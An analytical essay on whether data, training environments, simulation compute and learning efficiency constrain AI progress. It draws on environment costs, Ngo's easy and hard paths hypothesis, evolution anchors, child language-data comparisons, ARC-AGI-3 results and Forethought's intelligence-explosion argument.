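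Token prices now vary even more. Big Technology's *What I Got Wrong About Meta’s Muse* lists $50 per million output tokens for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and $4.25 for Meta's Muse Spark. The table shows how much compute $1 billion worth of tasks would use under each assumption. That budget buys 5 million tasks at $200 each, or 500,000 at $2,000 each.

| Assumption | Compute per task | Compute for 5 million tasks | Compute for 500,000 tasks |
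|---|---|---|---|
| Lower estimate, cheapest case | $10 | $50 million | $5 million |
| Muse Spark's price, 500,000 tokens per attempt | $680 | $3.4 billion | $340 million |
| Lower estimate, dearest case | $1,000 | $5 billion | $500 million |
| Mechanize's estimate | $2,400 | $12 billion | $1.2 billion |
| GPT-6 Astra's price, 500,000 tokens per attempt | $8,000 | $40 billion | $4 billion |

By Mechanize's estimate, compute costs 12 times as much as cheap tasks but only 1.2 times as much as expensive ones. By the lower estimate of compute costs, expensive tasks cost at least twice as much as the compute. The per-task figures are therefore not enough to tell whether environments are cheap compared with compute.

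Published training runs also use far fewer tasks than $1 billion would buy. Kourabi and Patel report that DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks taken from public projects. At $2,000 each, those tasks would have cost about $49 million. In the CodeMidas run, each task got 32 attempts of at most 516,096 tokens. At Mechanize's price, that is at most $248 of compute, about half the $480 that Mechanize expected per run.

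### Whether money is what limits supply

Total budgets give a clearer answer than prices per task. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s IPO and Our Collective Leap Of Faith* (2026) puts the company's infrastructure spending in 2025 at $7.3 billion. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Epoch AI). A billion dollars is about a seventh of the 2025 figure and a fortieth of the annual rate in that quarter. Much of that compute serves customers or goes to other kinds of training, but Anthropic could probably afford to spend several times as much on environments.

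The people Barber and Denain consulted described quality control as the main obstacle to making more tasks, whereas Kokotajlo's argument that money buys data would then suggest that no shortage can last. One founder said finding experts was fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work was hard. Another said the difficulty of making enough good tasks held back the company's revenue. A researcher at a smaller AI company worried that contractors might have a language model write the tasks.

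Sellers gain when buyers believe good tasks are scarce, so their claims deserve some caution. But the researchers who buy environments also complained about quality, and one said many copied websites were too buggy to be useful. Buyers also pay four to five times as much for exclusive use, which suggests that good environments are hard to replace.

Growth rates are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Mercor's revenue rose 70% in a year, while Anthropic's spending on compute grows about fourfold a year. If other suppliers of expert work grow at Mercor's rate, spending on compute will keep rising relative to spending on expert work. However, AI companies also build environments themselves, and Mercor's revenue doesn't include that work.

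Environments therefore probably limit training at present, because skilled people can check only so many tasks. This limit is easier to raise than the one on human-written text, because a company can train more reviewers, reuse its environments, pay for better ones, or have models do part of the checking.

### Environments that models write

The usual way to collect programming tasks automatically discards most of the material. One collection described by Kourabi and Patel began with 450,000 proposed changes to public projects and ended with 21,336 usable tasks, fewer than 5%. The rest had poor descriptions, lacked tests or failed some other check. Tasks like those of Ye and colleagues don't depend on records of proposed changes, because their agents need only the code.

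Models can also repair environments that don't work at first. In *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026), researchers at Beihang University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and IQuest Research had agents turn whole projects into tasks in which the learner rebuilds the project from a written description. Of 500 candidate projects, 169 produced a valid environment on the first attempt, and 347 did when agents could repair each one up to three times. The researchers made 10,159 environments in total.

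Simple environments are very cheap to generate. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) compares four methods that adapt existing command-line tasks, each of which used 2.3 million to 2.9 million tokens to produce 100 verified environments. Even at GPT-6 Astra's price of $50 per million tokens, each environment costs less than $1.50. Thorough checking costs more. For example, having models attempt a task ten times at 500,000 tokens per attempt costs $250 at the same price and about $21 at Muse Spark's. These costs are still within or below the range that buyers pay for tasks.

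After Ye and colleagues trained Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 on their tasks, it solved 21.7% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a test of repairing software, up from 10.0%. On ProgramBench, which tests building whole programs, the share of tasks it nearly completed rose from 4.5% to 21.5%. Neither test overlapped with the training tasks.

The same experiment shows how much the checks matter. Training on 1,000 checked tasks gave a DeepSWE score of 17.6%, 3,000 gave 19.1% and all 5,545 gave 21.7%. About 8,000 tasks that had not been cleaned or filtered gave 17.1%, slightly less than the 1,000 checked ones. As Mechanize warned, a developer who can generate tasks almost for free can still waste most of the compute on bad ones. Mechanize also expected AI companies to move away from generated tasks, but Xiaomi's results suggest that generated tasks can be good if other models check them carefully.

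*From Repositories to Training Environments* reports larger gains, but they are harder to interpret. The team trained a 35-billion-parameter model to imitate successful attempts by a much larger one, Qwen3.8-Max. The smaller model's score on a test of building complete projects rose from 23.8% to 46.4%, and it was still rising as the team added environments. When they instead trained it on slightly more attempts by the same teacher at tasks from six other public collections, it never scored above 25.2%, so the new environments clearly helped. But Qwen3.8-Max scores 55.9% on the same test, and the smaller model was partly catching up with its teacher. The developer of the strongest model has no such teacher and must rely on reinforcement learning, as Ye and colleagues did.

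Automatic generation works best where a program can reproduce the whole situation. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists systems that build environments for coding, office tools and games, including one in which agents break a working computer so that the learner can practise repairing it. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) points out that such methods only work for environments that someone can specify in code. The team that rebuilt whole projects worked mainly with Python, and excluded projects that need outside services, graphical interfaces or special hardware.

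Xiaomi has extended the approach to office work. Its agents build local imitations of professional software and fill them with documents and databases. A reviewing agent then checks that names, dates and totals agree. The company has thousands of these environments. They avoid the delays and limits of real online services, but the model in training encounters only the situations that the agents included.

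Specialised office work remains difficult for the best models. In August 2026, Halluminate tested seven of them on 88 tasks based on real company acquisitions, and the best average score was 51%. Deal professionals wrote and reviewed the tasks. One task required revising a contract using 160 files, 21 emails and four meeting notes while the terms of the deal kept changing. The models often relied on information that later messages had replaced. Halluminate builds and sells new environments that target such weaknesses, which requires people who know the work well enough to recognise the mistakes.

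Generated tasks lose their cost advantage when each attempt needs a real experiment. Kourabi and Patel note that a single biological experiment can cost hundreds to thousands of dollars and take hours or longer. At $500 per experiment, 64 attempts at one task would cost $32,000, about 67 times Mechanize's figure for one training run.

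## Whether general intelligence needs a special environment

A developer who can afford a million tasks still has to decide which ones to build. The choice matters little if almost any large and varied collection leads a capable model to general intelligence, but if only a few unusual environments do, the developer could spend billions on the wrong ones. In 2020, Richard Ngo, who proposed the test with 10,000 times the compute, described the disagreement between these two views.

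### Easy paths and hard paths

Ngo started from a type of model that would be generally intelligent with the right parameter values. He asked how much better the generally intelligent versions perform than the others in a given environment, and how easily training in that environment can find them.

The second question matters because training might get stuck before it reaches general intelligence. If each possible setting of the parameters is a point on a map, with height showing the loss, training starts at a random point and moves downhill in small steps. General intelligence may lie in the deepest valley, but a model that first reaches a shallow hollow tends to stay there, because every small step leads uphill. In Ngo's picture, the hollows represent narrow, specialised skills.

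The easy paths hypothesis holds that in many environments, generally intelligent models perform dramatically better than others and training can reach such models by a favourable route. The hard paths hypothesis holds that few environments straightforwardly reward general intelligence, even among complex ones made up of many separate tasks.

Whether general intelligence needs a special environment also depends on the learner. A perfect training method would find the best solution in any environment, so Ngo assumed methods fairly similar to today's. He also assumed that researchers would build little specific knowledge into their models, so that what a model learns would depend mainly on its environment.

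Ngo's main evidence for hard paths was the history of AI. Chess, Go and StarCraft all required less general intelligence than people had thought, and the programs that mastered them were useful only in their own game. He concluded that neural networks are very good at doing exactly what they get feedback for. Large ones can even memorise random answers.

Developers measure a model's loss on specific tasks, so they have no principled way to reward it for handling very different tasks that it has never tried. They can train it on more tasks, but never on the full range they want it to handle. They can also use regularisation methods, such as weight decay, to discourage memorising. Ngo expected regularisation to help, but he thought nobody understood whether it could produce the kind of generalisation that lets people do mathematics, which they never evolved to do.

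### What human evolution shows

General intelligence evolved in an environment that nobody designed, but this doesn't by itself show that ordinary environments are enough to produce it. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) compares the possibility that human-level intelligence develops on most planets that have life with the possibility that it develops on one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Either way, everyone who asks the question lives on a planet where it developed, so we can't infer which possibility is true just from the fact that we evolved. Ngo applied this observation selection effect to environments: our ancestors' surroundings were sufficient for general intelligence, but they may have been extremely unusual.

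The strength of this objection depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or 1,000 if it lands tails. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were chosen at random from the people who exist. Before you know your room number, you should therefore consider heads and tails equally likely. If you then learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms, heads becomes 100 times as likely as tails.

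Under the self-indication assumption, you should also favour hypotheses on which more people exist, so tails is 100 times as likely as heads before you see your room number. Applied to evolution, the assumption makes it about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely that intelligence is easy to evolve as that it is hard, almost regardless of what biologists discover. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people will object to such a strong conclusion from so little evidence. The assumption would also make us certain that infinitely many observers like us exist, as long as we gave that any probability above zero.

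Under the self-sampling assumption, the useful evidence comes from evolution outside our own line of descent, because our existence did not depend on it. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows and elephants, whose lines separated from ours about 300 million and 100 million years ago, are also very intelligent. Evolving a clever animal from a primitive nervous system therefore probably did not take extraordinary luck.

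But this evidence has gaps, since nervous systems evolved only once and so, as far as we know, did human-level intelligence. Shulman's slides list three possibilities that the animal evidence leaves open: human-level intelligence may be relatively easy to evolve, it may be a hard step from the level of a crow or a chimpanzee, or the wormlike ancestor may by luck have had a brain that was unusually easy to extend.

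Timing gives a further clue. If someone has an hour to pick several locks by trial and error, and some of the locks would normally take days, then in the attempts that succeed, each hard lock takes about the same time on average, and about as much time is left at the end. The time left over therefore limits how many hard locks there can have been.

Earth may have about 1.1 billion habitable years left. If intelligence took seven hard steps to evolve, only 21% of the planets where it evolved would have had it as early as Earth did. By the same reasoning, at most one hard step probably occurred in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees last shared an ancestor.

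This is evidence against a long series of lucky circumstances in our recent past, but there could still have been one. Ngo lists many factors that may have pushed our ancestors towards general intelligence, including large groups, cooked meat, cooperative hunting, long childhoods, teaching, dexterous fingers and a capable voice. If general intelligence required all of them together, a developer might find it hard to design an environment that works as well.

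### Animals with free brains

Ngo tried to separate the environment's role from the brain's with a thought experiment. An animal species gets as many neurons as people have, without extra weight or energy use. Its body stays the same, and only its brain evolves, for a hundred million years without human interference. Many species should become generally intelligent if suitable environments are common, and few if they are rare.

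A leopard with such a brain might hunt better, but it lives alone and would gain little from language. Dolphins live in groups but have no hands for making tools. Crows are better candidates, since they live with other crows and can use their beaks as tools. Shulman and Bostrom mention one that bent a wire into a hook to lift out a bucket of food.

Ngo expected almost every species to gain new narrow abilities, but most to fall short of advanced mathematics or scientific laws. Some would have no use for language or be unable to handle complex tools. Others would quickly learn to exploit the animals around them so well that more intelligence would help them little.

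One reader took the argument to be that elephants failed to become as intelligent as people although they live long, have large brains and live in groups. Ngo replied that this history is weak evidence, because any species that had succeeded would be asking why the others had not. His claim was that elephants would not succeed even if their brains used no energy and they had more time.

Nobody can run this experiment, so the result depends on intuition. Ngo also conceded that the selection effect distorts it. Chimpanzees and even distantly related animals share features with us that may have been essential, such as sexual selection or the limited capacity of DNA, which may keep brains from simply memorising. An AI system would not have these features unless somebody thought to add them.

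Researchers can run much smaller evolutionary experiments. The Kempner Institute's *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?* describes a Harvard project in which agents with small neural networks live on a grid with resources, obstacles and other agents. The agents change only through mutation and are selected only by survival. These worlds are much simpler than any animal's environment, so a failure to produce general intelligence in them would provide little evidence about Ngo's hypotheses.

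The experiment also applies only to natural environments, whereas developers design theirs. Ngo answered that they may not know which features to include. Tool use may be essential, and he doubted that simulations would soon allow objects to interact as flexibly as real ones do. Training an AI to invent scientific theories might require thousands or millions of example theories, and people have not produced that many.

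### Text as a ready-made environment

Ngo largely accepted the objection that environments were not what held researchers back in 2020, but he suggested that better data might still have helped. For example, someone could have carefully labeled which passages in GPT-3's training text were well reasoned. Developers have since moved in this direction by paying specialists for worked solutions and rewarding models for reasoning that reaches the right answer.

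A more serious objection is that AI doesn't have to repeat evolution's slowest steps. For language to evolve, some individuals had to put meaning into sounds while others tried to extract it, and neither skill was much use alone. Similarly, a technological society requires abilities that are of little use to anyone who doesn't already live in one. A model trained on text gets language and much of human culture from the start. The reader who raised this point thought that GPT-3 had already learned many human-like concepts and that its architecture limited it more than its environment did.

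Ngo accepted the point about inheritance and edited his essay, but he still doubted that GPT-3 could reason. He argued that writing fluently without reasoning would be the same kind of evidence as playing Go without reasoning, though much weaker. For Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, the hard paths hypothesis had been one of the main reasons to expect general intelligence later than many of his colleagues did. After seeing how many different things GPT-3 could do, he changed his estimate and gave more weight to the possibility that designing the environment would not be very hard. Ngo agreed that GPT-3 had made the environment seem less important.

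Later language models have strengthened this evidence, but they show only that one environment, human text, can take AI far toward general intelligence. Generally intelligent people wrote that text, drawing on what evolution and culture had already produced. Suitable environments could therefore still be rare, and developers could have been lucky that one already existed. The hard paths hypothesis would then matter mainly for skills that people have not written down.

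### How far training carries over

Whether developers need a separate environment for each of those skills depends on how broadly a model can apply what it learns. Recent experiments with environments and robots give mixed results. Xiaomi's model improved on two tests that did not overlap with its training tasks, but both the tests and the training were about programming.

One team had agents turn whole projects into training tasks. Training on these tasks nearly doubled its model's score on building complete projects, while training on tasks from other public collections barely raised it. In both cases the same stronger model supplied plenty of good examples, so the large difference came from the choice of tasks. The experiment tested imitation, and reinforcement learning may transfer differently.

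Generalist's robot did far better after pretraining on recordings of people, but it still needed some data of its own for each task.

Pretraining on very varied material seems to help with almost everything, while later training on particular tasks helps mainly with similar ones. The models' weak results in Halluminate's test of company acquisitions fit this pattern, although the tasks may simply have been hard. If the pattern holds, developers will need environments for many separate areas of work, as Forethought suspects.

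### What it costs to run a world

A developer who knew which environment to build would also need compute to run it. Cotra's formula for training compute includes only the model's compute, not the environment's. This omission makes almost no difference for text, code, images and video, because reading a token from storage takes far less compute than running a large model on it.

Cotra thought it likely that the model would use most of the compute even if training required a rich simulated world. As she understood it, game-playing programs already used roughly as much compute as the games they played, and she expected larger models to play the same games better. If the world needed several intelligent agents, they could all be copies of the model.

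One of Cotra's estimates of the computation needed for human-level AI is based on all the computation that animal brains have performed. It assumes that an average of 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, each performing about 10⁴ FLOP per second, as a tiny worm might, for 10¹⁶ seconds, which gives a total of 10⁴¹ FLOP. Some forecasters treat this total as an upper limit because they think rerunning evolution would surely be enough. Sempere (2022) doubted that it is an upper limit in *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*.

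Sempere objected that a neuron responds to what the animal senses, so a simulation also has to calculate the animal's environment. AlphaGo, for example, needed a Go board as well as a network. To find out how much compute this adds, he asked what the least detailed world is in which natural selection could still produce intelligent life, and how much compute it would take to simulate that world.

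Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, spent about fifteen hours on Sempere's first question and made little progress. They also noticed that answering it would defeat the purpose of the evolution anchor, which is appealing because it relies on what evolution actually did. Basing the estimate on a smaller, simpler world would replace this with a guess about what might be enough.

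Possible answers to the second question differ enormously. The table combines figures from Ahuja and Schmidt and from a commenter on Sempere's post, who imagined giving each part of the Earth its own graphics processor.

| What the simulation covers | FLOP per simulated second | Total over 10¹⁶ seconds |
|---|---|---|
| One game of Minecraft | 5 × 10¹¹ | 5 × 10²⁷ |
| The atmosphere, on hardware built for weather research | 4 × 10¹³ | 4 × 10²⁹ |
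| The Earth's surface, with 10¹² FLOP per second for every 10-metre square | 5 × 10²⁴ | 5 × 10⁴⁰ |
| Animal brains alone, as Cotra assumed | 10²⁵ | 10⁴¹ |
| Surroundings for every worm, at 10¹¹ FLOP per second each | 10³² | 10⁴⁸ |
| Every atom of all living things and their surroundings | 10⁴⁴ | 10⁶⁰ |

Minecraft and the weather model would add almost nothing to Cotra's total, but a single game of Minecraft could not hold 10²¹ animals. Simulating the whole surface would add about 50%, which is small next to the other uncertainties. The extra compute becomes a problem only if every worm needs detailed surroundings. The commenter doubted that worms matter much and preferred to simulate that much detail only for creatures about the size of people, which would take far less compute. The atomic figure is the least informative because it assumes one FLOP per second for each atom, which is probably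 much too low, and an arbitrary factor of a million for everything other than people.

The selection effect could also increase the compute needed, because if intelligence arose on Earth by luck, simulating one Earth would probably not be enough. Ahuja and Schmidt report an estimate by Ege Erdil that this could multiply the compute by up to a million. Under the same model of hard steps, no increase is needed if all the abilities that matter appeared within the last 10 million years.

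### Simple games and competing agents

One reply to Sempere is that nobody would copy nature so closely. An AI might instead play fairly simple games for an enormously long time, so the model would still use most of the compute. Shulman and Bostrom had similarly argued that an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning would probably work better than an imitation of nature, and that a test could measure an organism's ability with far less computation than its brain performs in a lifetime.

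By one estimate, simulating the last billion years of nervous system evolution within one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second, while the fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10¹⁶. Avoiding evolution's inefficiencies might reduce the requirement by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, but there was no basis for choosing among these figures.

However, the reply about simple games relies on much of the easy paths hypothesis. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaStar played simple games for a very long time by human standards and became good at those games. If general intelligence requires a special environment, that environment may take a lot of compute to simulate. Cotra suggested that some abstract mathematical environments might be rich yet take little compute, and thought they would probably be sufficient, but she was not confident.

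Karnofsky's suggestion that AI systems could compete with one another offers a way around this. Most of the difficulty would then come from the other agents, so the landscape could stay simple and take little compute to run. AlphaGo Zero also learned through competition, but a Go player can only place stones, so nothing rewarded it for deceiving an opponent, forming an alliance or inventing a tool. Competition can teach agents to do such things only in a world that allows them. Building that world might take little compute but a lot of ingenuity.

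Competition also makes the simulation harder to divide among computers. Sempere pointed out that when many agents act on one another and on their surroundings, some parts have to wait for others. The commenter who had proposed using graphics processors agreed that such a run could last dozens of years even if the compute were available.

Forecasters disagree about how much any of this delays human-level AI. Cotra gave the evolution estimate only 10% probability, and Sempere thought most people should change their forecasts by between 0.1% and 10%. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* rejects the comparison with evolution, because people will probably write the main learning algorithm instead of searching for it as evolution did.

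The objection matters more for Karnofsky, who called the evolution estimate very conservative and noted that it still gave about a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2100. If simulating the environment multiplied the computation needed to rerun evolution by a million, and the price of compute halved every two and a half years, as Cotra assumed, rerunning evolution would become affordable about 50 years later. Better learning algorithms might shorten that delay, but they would not necessarily reduce the computation needed to simulate a world.

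## Whether better learning algorithms remove the need for data

Better learning algorithms might end the shortages of text, experience and tasks, as well as make up for a missing environment. People reach adult ability on one lifetime of mostly ordinary experience, so a system that learned as well as they do would need neither trillions of words nor millions of games. If so, all three shortages come from poor algorithms. Kokotajlo used a short version of this argument against greghb, and it is the strongest general reply to the claim that data is a separate constraint.

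### A lifetime of words

Someone who read four words a second for 32 years (about 10⁹ seconds), without sleeping, would read 4 × 10⁹ words. The largest published total for training text is the open multilingual model's 36 trillion tokens, or about 27 trillion words, which is almost 7,000 times as many.

Real people take in far fewer words. In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, Michael Frank (2023) estimated that a child hears from about 100,000 up to a million words a month, depending on how much talk surrounds them. Reading two or three books a week adds roughly 10 million words a year. The table compares his totals with the 27 trillion words.

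| Learner | Words | How many times more the model read |
|---|---|---|
| Age 5, little language | 6 million | 4.5 million |
| Age 5, much language | 60 million | 450,000 |
| Age 20, little language, no books | 30 million | 900,000 |
| Age 20, much language, many books | 400 million | 68,000 |
| Non-stop reader for 32 years | 4 billion | 6,800 |

Frank compared people with the smaller models of 2023 and found a data gap of three to five orders of magnitude. In the talk *Bridging the data gap between children and AI models* (Frank, 2025), he put it at at least three to four orders of magnitude, and sometimes six. He stresses that even a child who hears little language can learn the rules of a new board game at school, while a language model trained on as few words could at best continue a text incoherently.

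The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. They learn dozens of languages, several programming languages, and more law and medicine than any one person knows. Nobody has measured how much text a model would need to learn only what one adult knows. Frank also notes that researchers give children simple tasks with a lot of help but test models on hard reasoning. But these differences would have to account for a factor of tens of thousands to explain the whole gap, which seems unlikely.

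Frank considers three explanations for people's data efficiency: evolution prepared the brain, the senses supply much more than words, and children learn language in conversation. Learning in conversation resembles DAgger, a method in which an expert corrects the learner's own attempts. A child who calls a cat a dog hears the right word at once, while a model in pretraining trains on text that wasn't written in response to its output. The other two explanations are now the main objections to the claim that people need little data.

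### What a child sees

In 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that word counts leave out most of a child's data. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. The two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres, and if each fibre carried 10 bytes per second, they would deliver about 10¹⁵ bytes in that time. LeCun compared this with 10 trillion tokens of text at 2 bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes, so the child would have received more than 50 times as much.

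The result depends heavily on the assumed rate. In later talks LeCun used 1 byte per fibre per second, which gives about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes. At 4 bytes per token, the open multilingual model's 36 trillion tokens come to 1.4 × 10¹⁴ bytes, slightly more than the child's total.

People born blind never receive this visual data. Their auditory nerves have about 60,000 fibres, 3% of the number in the optic nerves. Yet in the 1980s Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman found that young blind children learned to talk much as sighted children do, and could even use "look" to mean exploring with the hands. Touch also supplies a great many bytes, as a defender of LeCun's argument could reply, but Madeleine, the patient Lenat described, was exceptionally well informed although she was blind and had never used her hands. Vision helps, but a large volume of visual data can't be what makes people learn efficiently.

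The number of raw bytes in a dataset is also a poor measure of how much one can learn from it. Uncompressed high-definition video takes about 150 megabytes per second, but streaming services send less than 1 megabyte per second with little visible loss, because each frame is nearly the same as the last. Much of what remains describes the texture of walls, clothes and leaves. People write text to tell others something, so one can probably learn much more about most subjects from a byte of text. Video is better for learning how objects fall and how hands move, which people rarely describe in writing.

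Even if LeCun is right, it doesn't follow that data is scarce. Sixteen thousand hours is less than two years of video, and Goldberg estimated that YouTube holds 35,000 years of it. AI would then lack an algorithm that can learn from video the way a child learns from looking.

### What evolution supplies

greghb's objection was that evolution had already shaped the infant brain. If evolution did the equivalent of pretraining, a newborn already benefits from hundreds of millions of years of other animals' experience, and its later efficiency says little about a network that starts from random parameters.

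In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador examined how much of the brain's wiring genes could specify. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each one of four possibilities, so it holds at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, and identifying the neuron each one connects to takes about 37 bits, because 2³⁷ is slightly more than the number of neurons. A complete wiring list would therefore need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Since genes cannot specify every connection in an adult brain, they must encode general rules for growing one, together with some innate abilities and tendencies.

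The small size of the human genome supports the view that AI lacks the right learning algorithm rather than enough data. The genome is less than a gigabyte and contains whatever makes people learn efficiently, so a modest amount of code might reproduce that efficiency. Chimpanzees share most of our genome but don't learn subjects such as physics, so the part that separates their learning from ours is smaller still.

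The size of the human genome, about 750 megabytes, limits how much detailed knowledge a baby can inherit. It doesn't show how much trial and error evolution needed to produce that genome, because a small result can take an enormous amount of experience to find. A language model with 750 million parameters, stored at one byte each, is also 750 megabytes, and developers train models of about that size on trillions of tokens.

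Researchers could avoid repeating that search if they wrote the learning procedure themselves. Karnofsky thought it more likely that they would have to train a network until it learned as people do. That training would take a great deal of data, but the network would then need only a little for each new skill.

### Contests with a fixed amount of text

In the BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, researchers train language models on 10 million or 100 million words, about as much as a child hears. Frank thinks it is a good way to compare learning methods because every entrant has the same data. But he worries that even the best design might fail without the kind of talk children get, in which adults discuss what is happening around them.

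After the first round, the organisers reported that on some of their tests, which mostly cover grammar and language understanding, the best entries had outperformed models trained on trillions of words. Many teams had tried to imitate childhood by ordering the text from easy to hard, but this mostly failed. In the 2024 round, entries that used more compute tended to score higher even though the amount of text was fixed. No entry trained on both text and images beat the organisers' baseline that year. This is weak evidence against LeCun's view, because the models were small and had seen few images.

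Grammar is probably one of the easier things to learn from little text, and none of these small models could do a person's job or follow a long argument. The tenfold data saving in the Slowrun challenge closes only about one of the almost five orders of magnitude between the amount of text a heavy reader takes in and the amount used to train a large model. Forethought also concedes that it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of training from scratch has improved over time.

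### Learning an unfamiliar game

Trained models have become much better at learning something new. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026 to test this ability. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and accepts a few actions, such as pressing one of five keys or clicking a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, which limits how much a model can use what it has read.

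People can solve all of the games, but not everyone solves every game. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only those that at least two people finished the first time they saw them. For many of the games, six or more of the ten finished.

The score depends on how many actions the player takes. An action is a move that changes the state of the game, while a model's reasoning and any other internal steps are free. The score therefore measures how much interactive experience a player needs, and lets a model use as much compute as it likes to think between moves. *VISTA* (2026) gives the formula from the official scoring program for each completed level:

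S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

Here h is the upper median number of actions among first-time players who completed the level, and a is the number the AI took. An AI that takes h actions gets full credit. Taking 1.5 times as many earns 44%, twice as many earns 25%, and five times as many earns 4%, at which point the foundation ends the attempt. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) calls this scoring rule a quadratic penalty on exploration.

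An unfinished level earns nothing, and later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1 to 5, which add up to 15. An AI that finishes the first three levels with twice as many actions as a person gets 0.25 × 6/15, or 10%, for the game. One that finishes the first four as efficiently as a person gets 10/15, or 67%. The total score is the average over all games.

When the foundation released the games, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.16% for a newer Anthropic model. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for Astra with the Standard harness. A harness is the software that connects the model to the game and determines what information it keeps between moves. The Standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes.

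ARC Prize also tested Astra with a harness that keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Astra scored 99.9% with this harness. In one run, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected the number of actions to keep distinguishing people from AI.

Memory accounts for much of the difference between the two scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar gain for an earlier model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 96.7% in the second harness even with its reasoning effort set to none. People remember what they were thinking a move ago, so the 99.9% is arguably the fairer comparison with them, while the 62.7% is better for comparing models from different companies.

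The gains may have come partly from practice on similar games. The foundation describes how a developer can have a model invent tasks like those in a test, solve them, check the answers and train on millions of the results. It believes this happened, deliberately or not, with earlier versions of the test, partly because Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colour code without being told it. ARC-AGI-3 games run at 1,000 frames per second or more, so practice on imitations would take little compute. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public and could have targeted such puzzles, though this doesn't show that Anthropic trained it on the test's own games. The foundation tried to prevent narrow practice from helping by making the hidden games very different from the public ones.

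If the gains on ARC-AGI-3 come from practice on imitations of its games, the benchmark resembles Go, where compute can produce the experience. If they don't, the result supports Karnofsky's expectation that, after enough training, a network can learn as quickly as people do. The result would also be close to Cotra's example of a model that learns unfamiliar video games as fast as a person, though the ARC-AGI-3 games are much simpler.

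Astra had already trained on far more text than any person reads, and its efficiency on ARC Prize's games doesn't account for that training. The games also have fixed rules and clear goals, and a person needs at most about 20 minutes for each. ARC Prize says they don't represent the complexity of the real world.

### Forethought's way around the shortage

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) makes the most detailed case that better algorithms will overcome a data shortage. A software intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster on roughly fixed hardware. The paper accepts that today's algorithms would need enormous amounts of data to automate the whole economy. But it predicts that AI companies will automate AI research first, and that the automated researchers will find a much more efficient learning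 algorithm.

The argument starts from the premise that AI can take over AI research. Forethought says the explosion starts when a company would make as much progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. Because the two have different strengths, together they might do ten times the work of the people alone, which Forethought roughly estimates would triple the pace of software progress and double the pace of AI progress overall. Forethought thinks a shortage of data could significantly delay reaching this point, partly because reinforcement learning still seems to generalise poorly. It also says it hasn't focused on this step, so its confidence applies mostly to what happens afterwards.

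The next premise is that research keeps accelerating without more data. Forethought concedes two delays, one at the human-quality ceiling and another whenever AI invents a technique that nobody has written about. It calls the second delay the "paradigm tax". AI might match people on existing techniques and then fall behind them on the techniques it invents.

Forethought argues that these delays slow every step but don't stop the acceleration. Suppose AI would take four months to get from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If each step took 50% longer, the first would take six months and the second a month and a half, so the second would still be much faster. Forethought would be surprised if both delays together more than doubled the length of the intelligence explosion.

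The example assumes that the handicap is the same at each step, but it could grow, for instance if checking becomes harder as the work improves. With a first step of six months, progress would stop accelerating only if the handicap made the second step take more than six times as long as it otherwise would. The conclusion therefore holds even if the assumptions about data are considerably wrong, provided the explosion would otherwise be as fast as the example assumes. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* reports an estimate that a shortage of compute alone would cut the returns to research to about a third, which is too low for acceleration. It also proposes experiments to isolate the role of data in past gains.

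Forethought then has to show that automated researchers will find an efficient learner. It gives four routes: better training from scratch, in-context learning (a model picks up a skill from the material it is given, without changing its parameters), synthetic data, and entirely new approaches. Humans are proof that such a learner is possible, but their existence, like the size of the genome, doesn't show how long it will take to find one. ARC-AGI-3 is the best evidence for in-context learning, since Astra's parameters presumably stayed the same while it played.

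### From a data centre to the rest of the economy

An efficient learning algorithm developed on software tasks would still have to work on other tasks. Forethought argues that learning algorithms generalise much better than trained networks. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's algorithm learned both games. Researchers designed the transformer for text, but it also works for images, sound and robotics. Human learning evolved for life on the savanna, and people now use it to study string theory.

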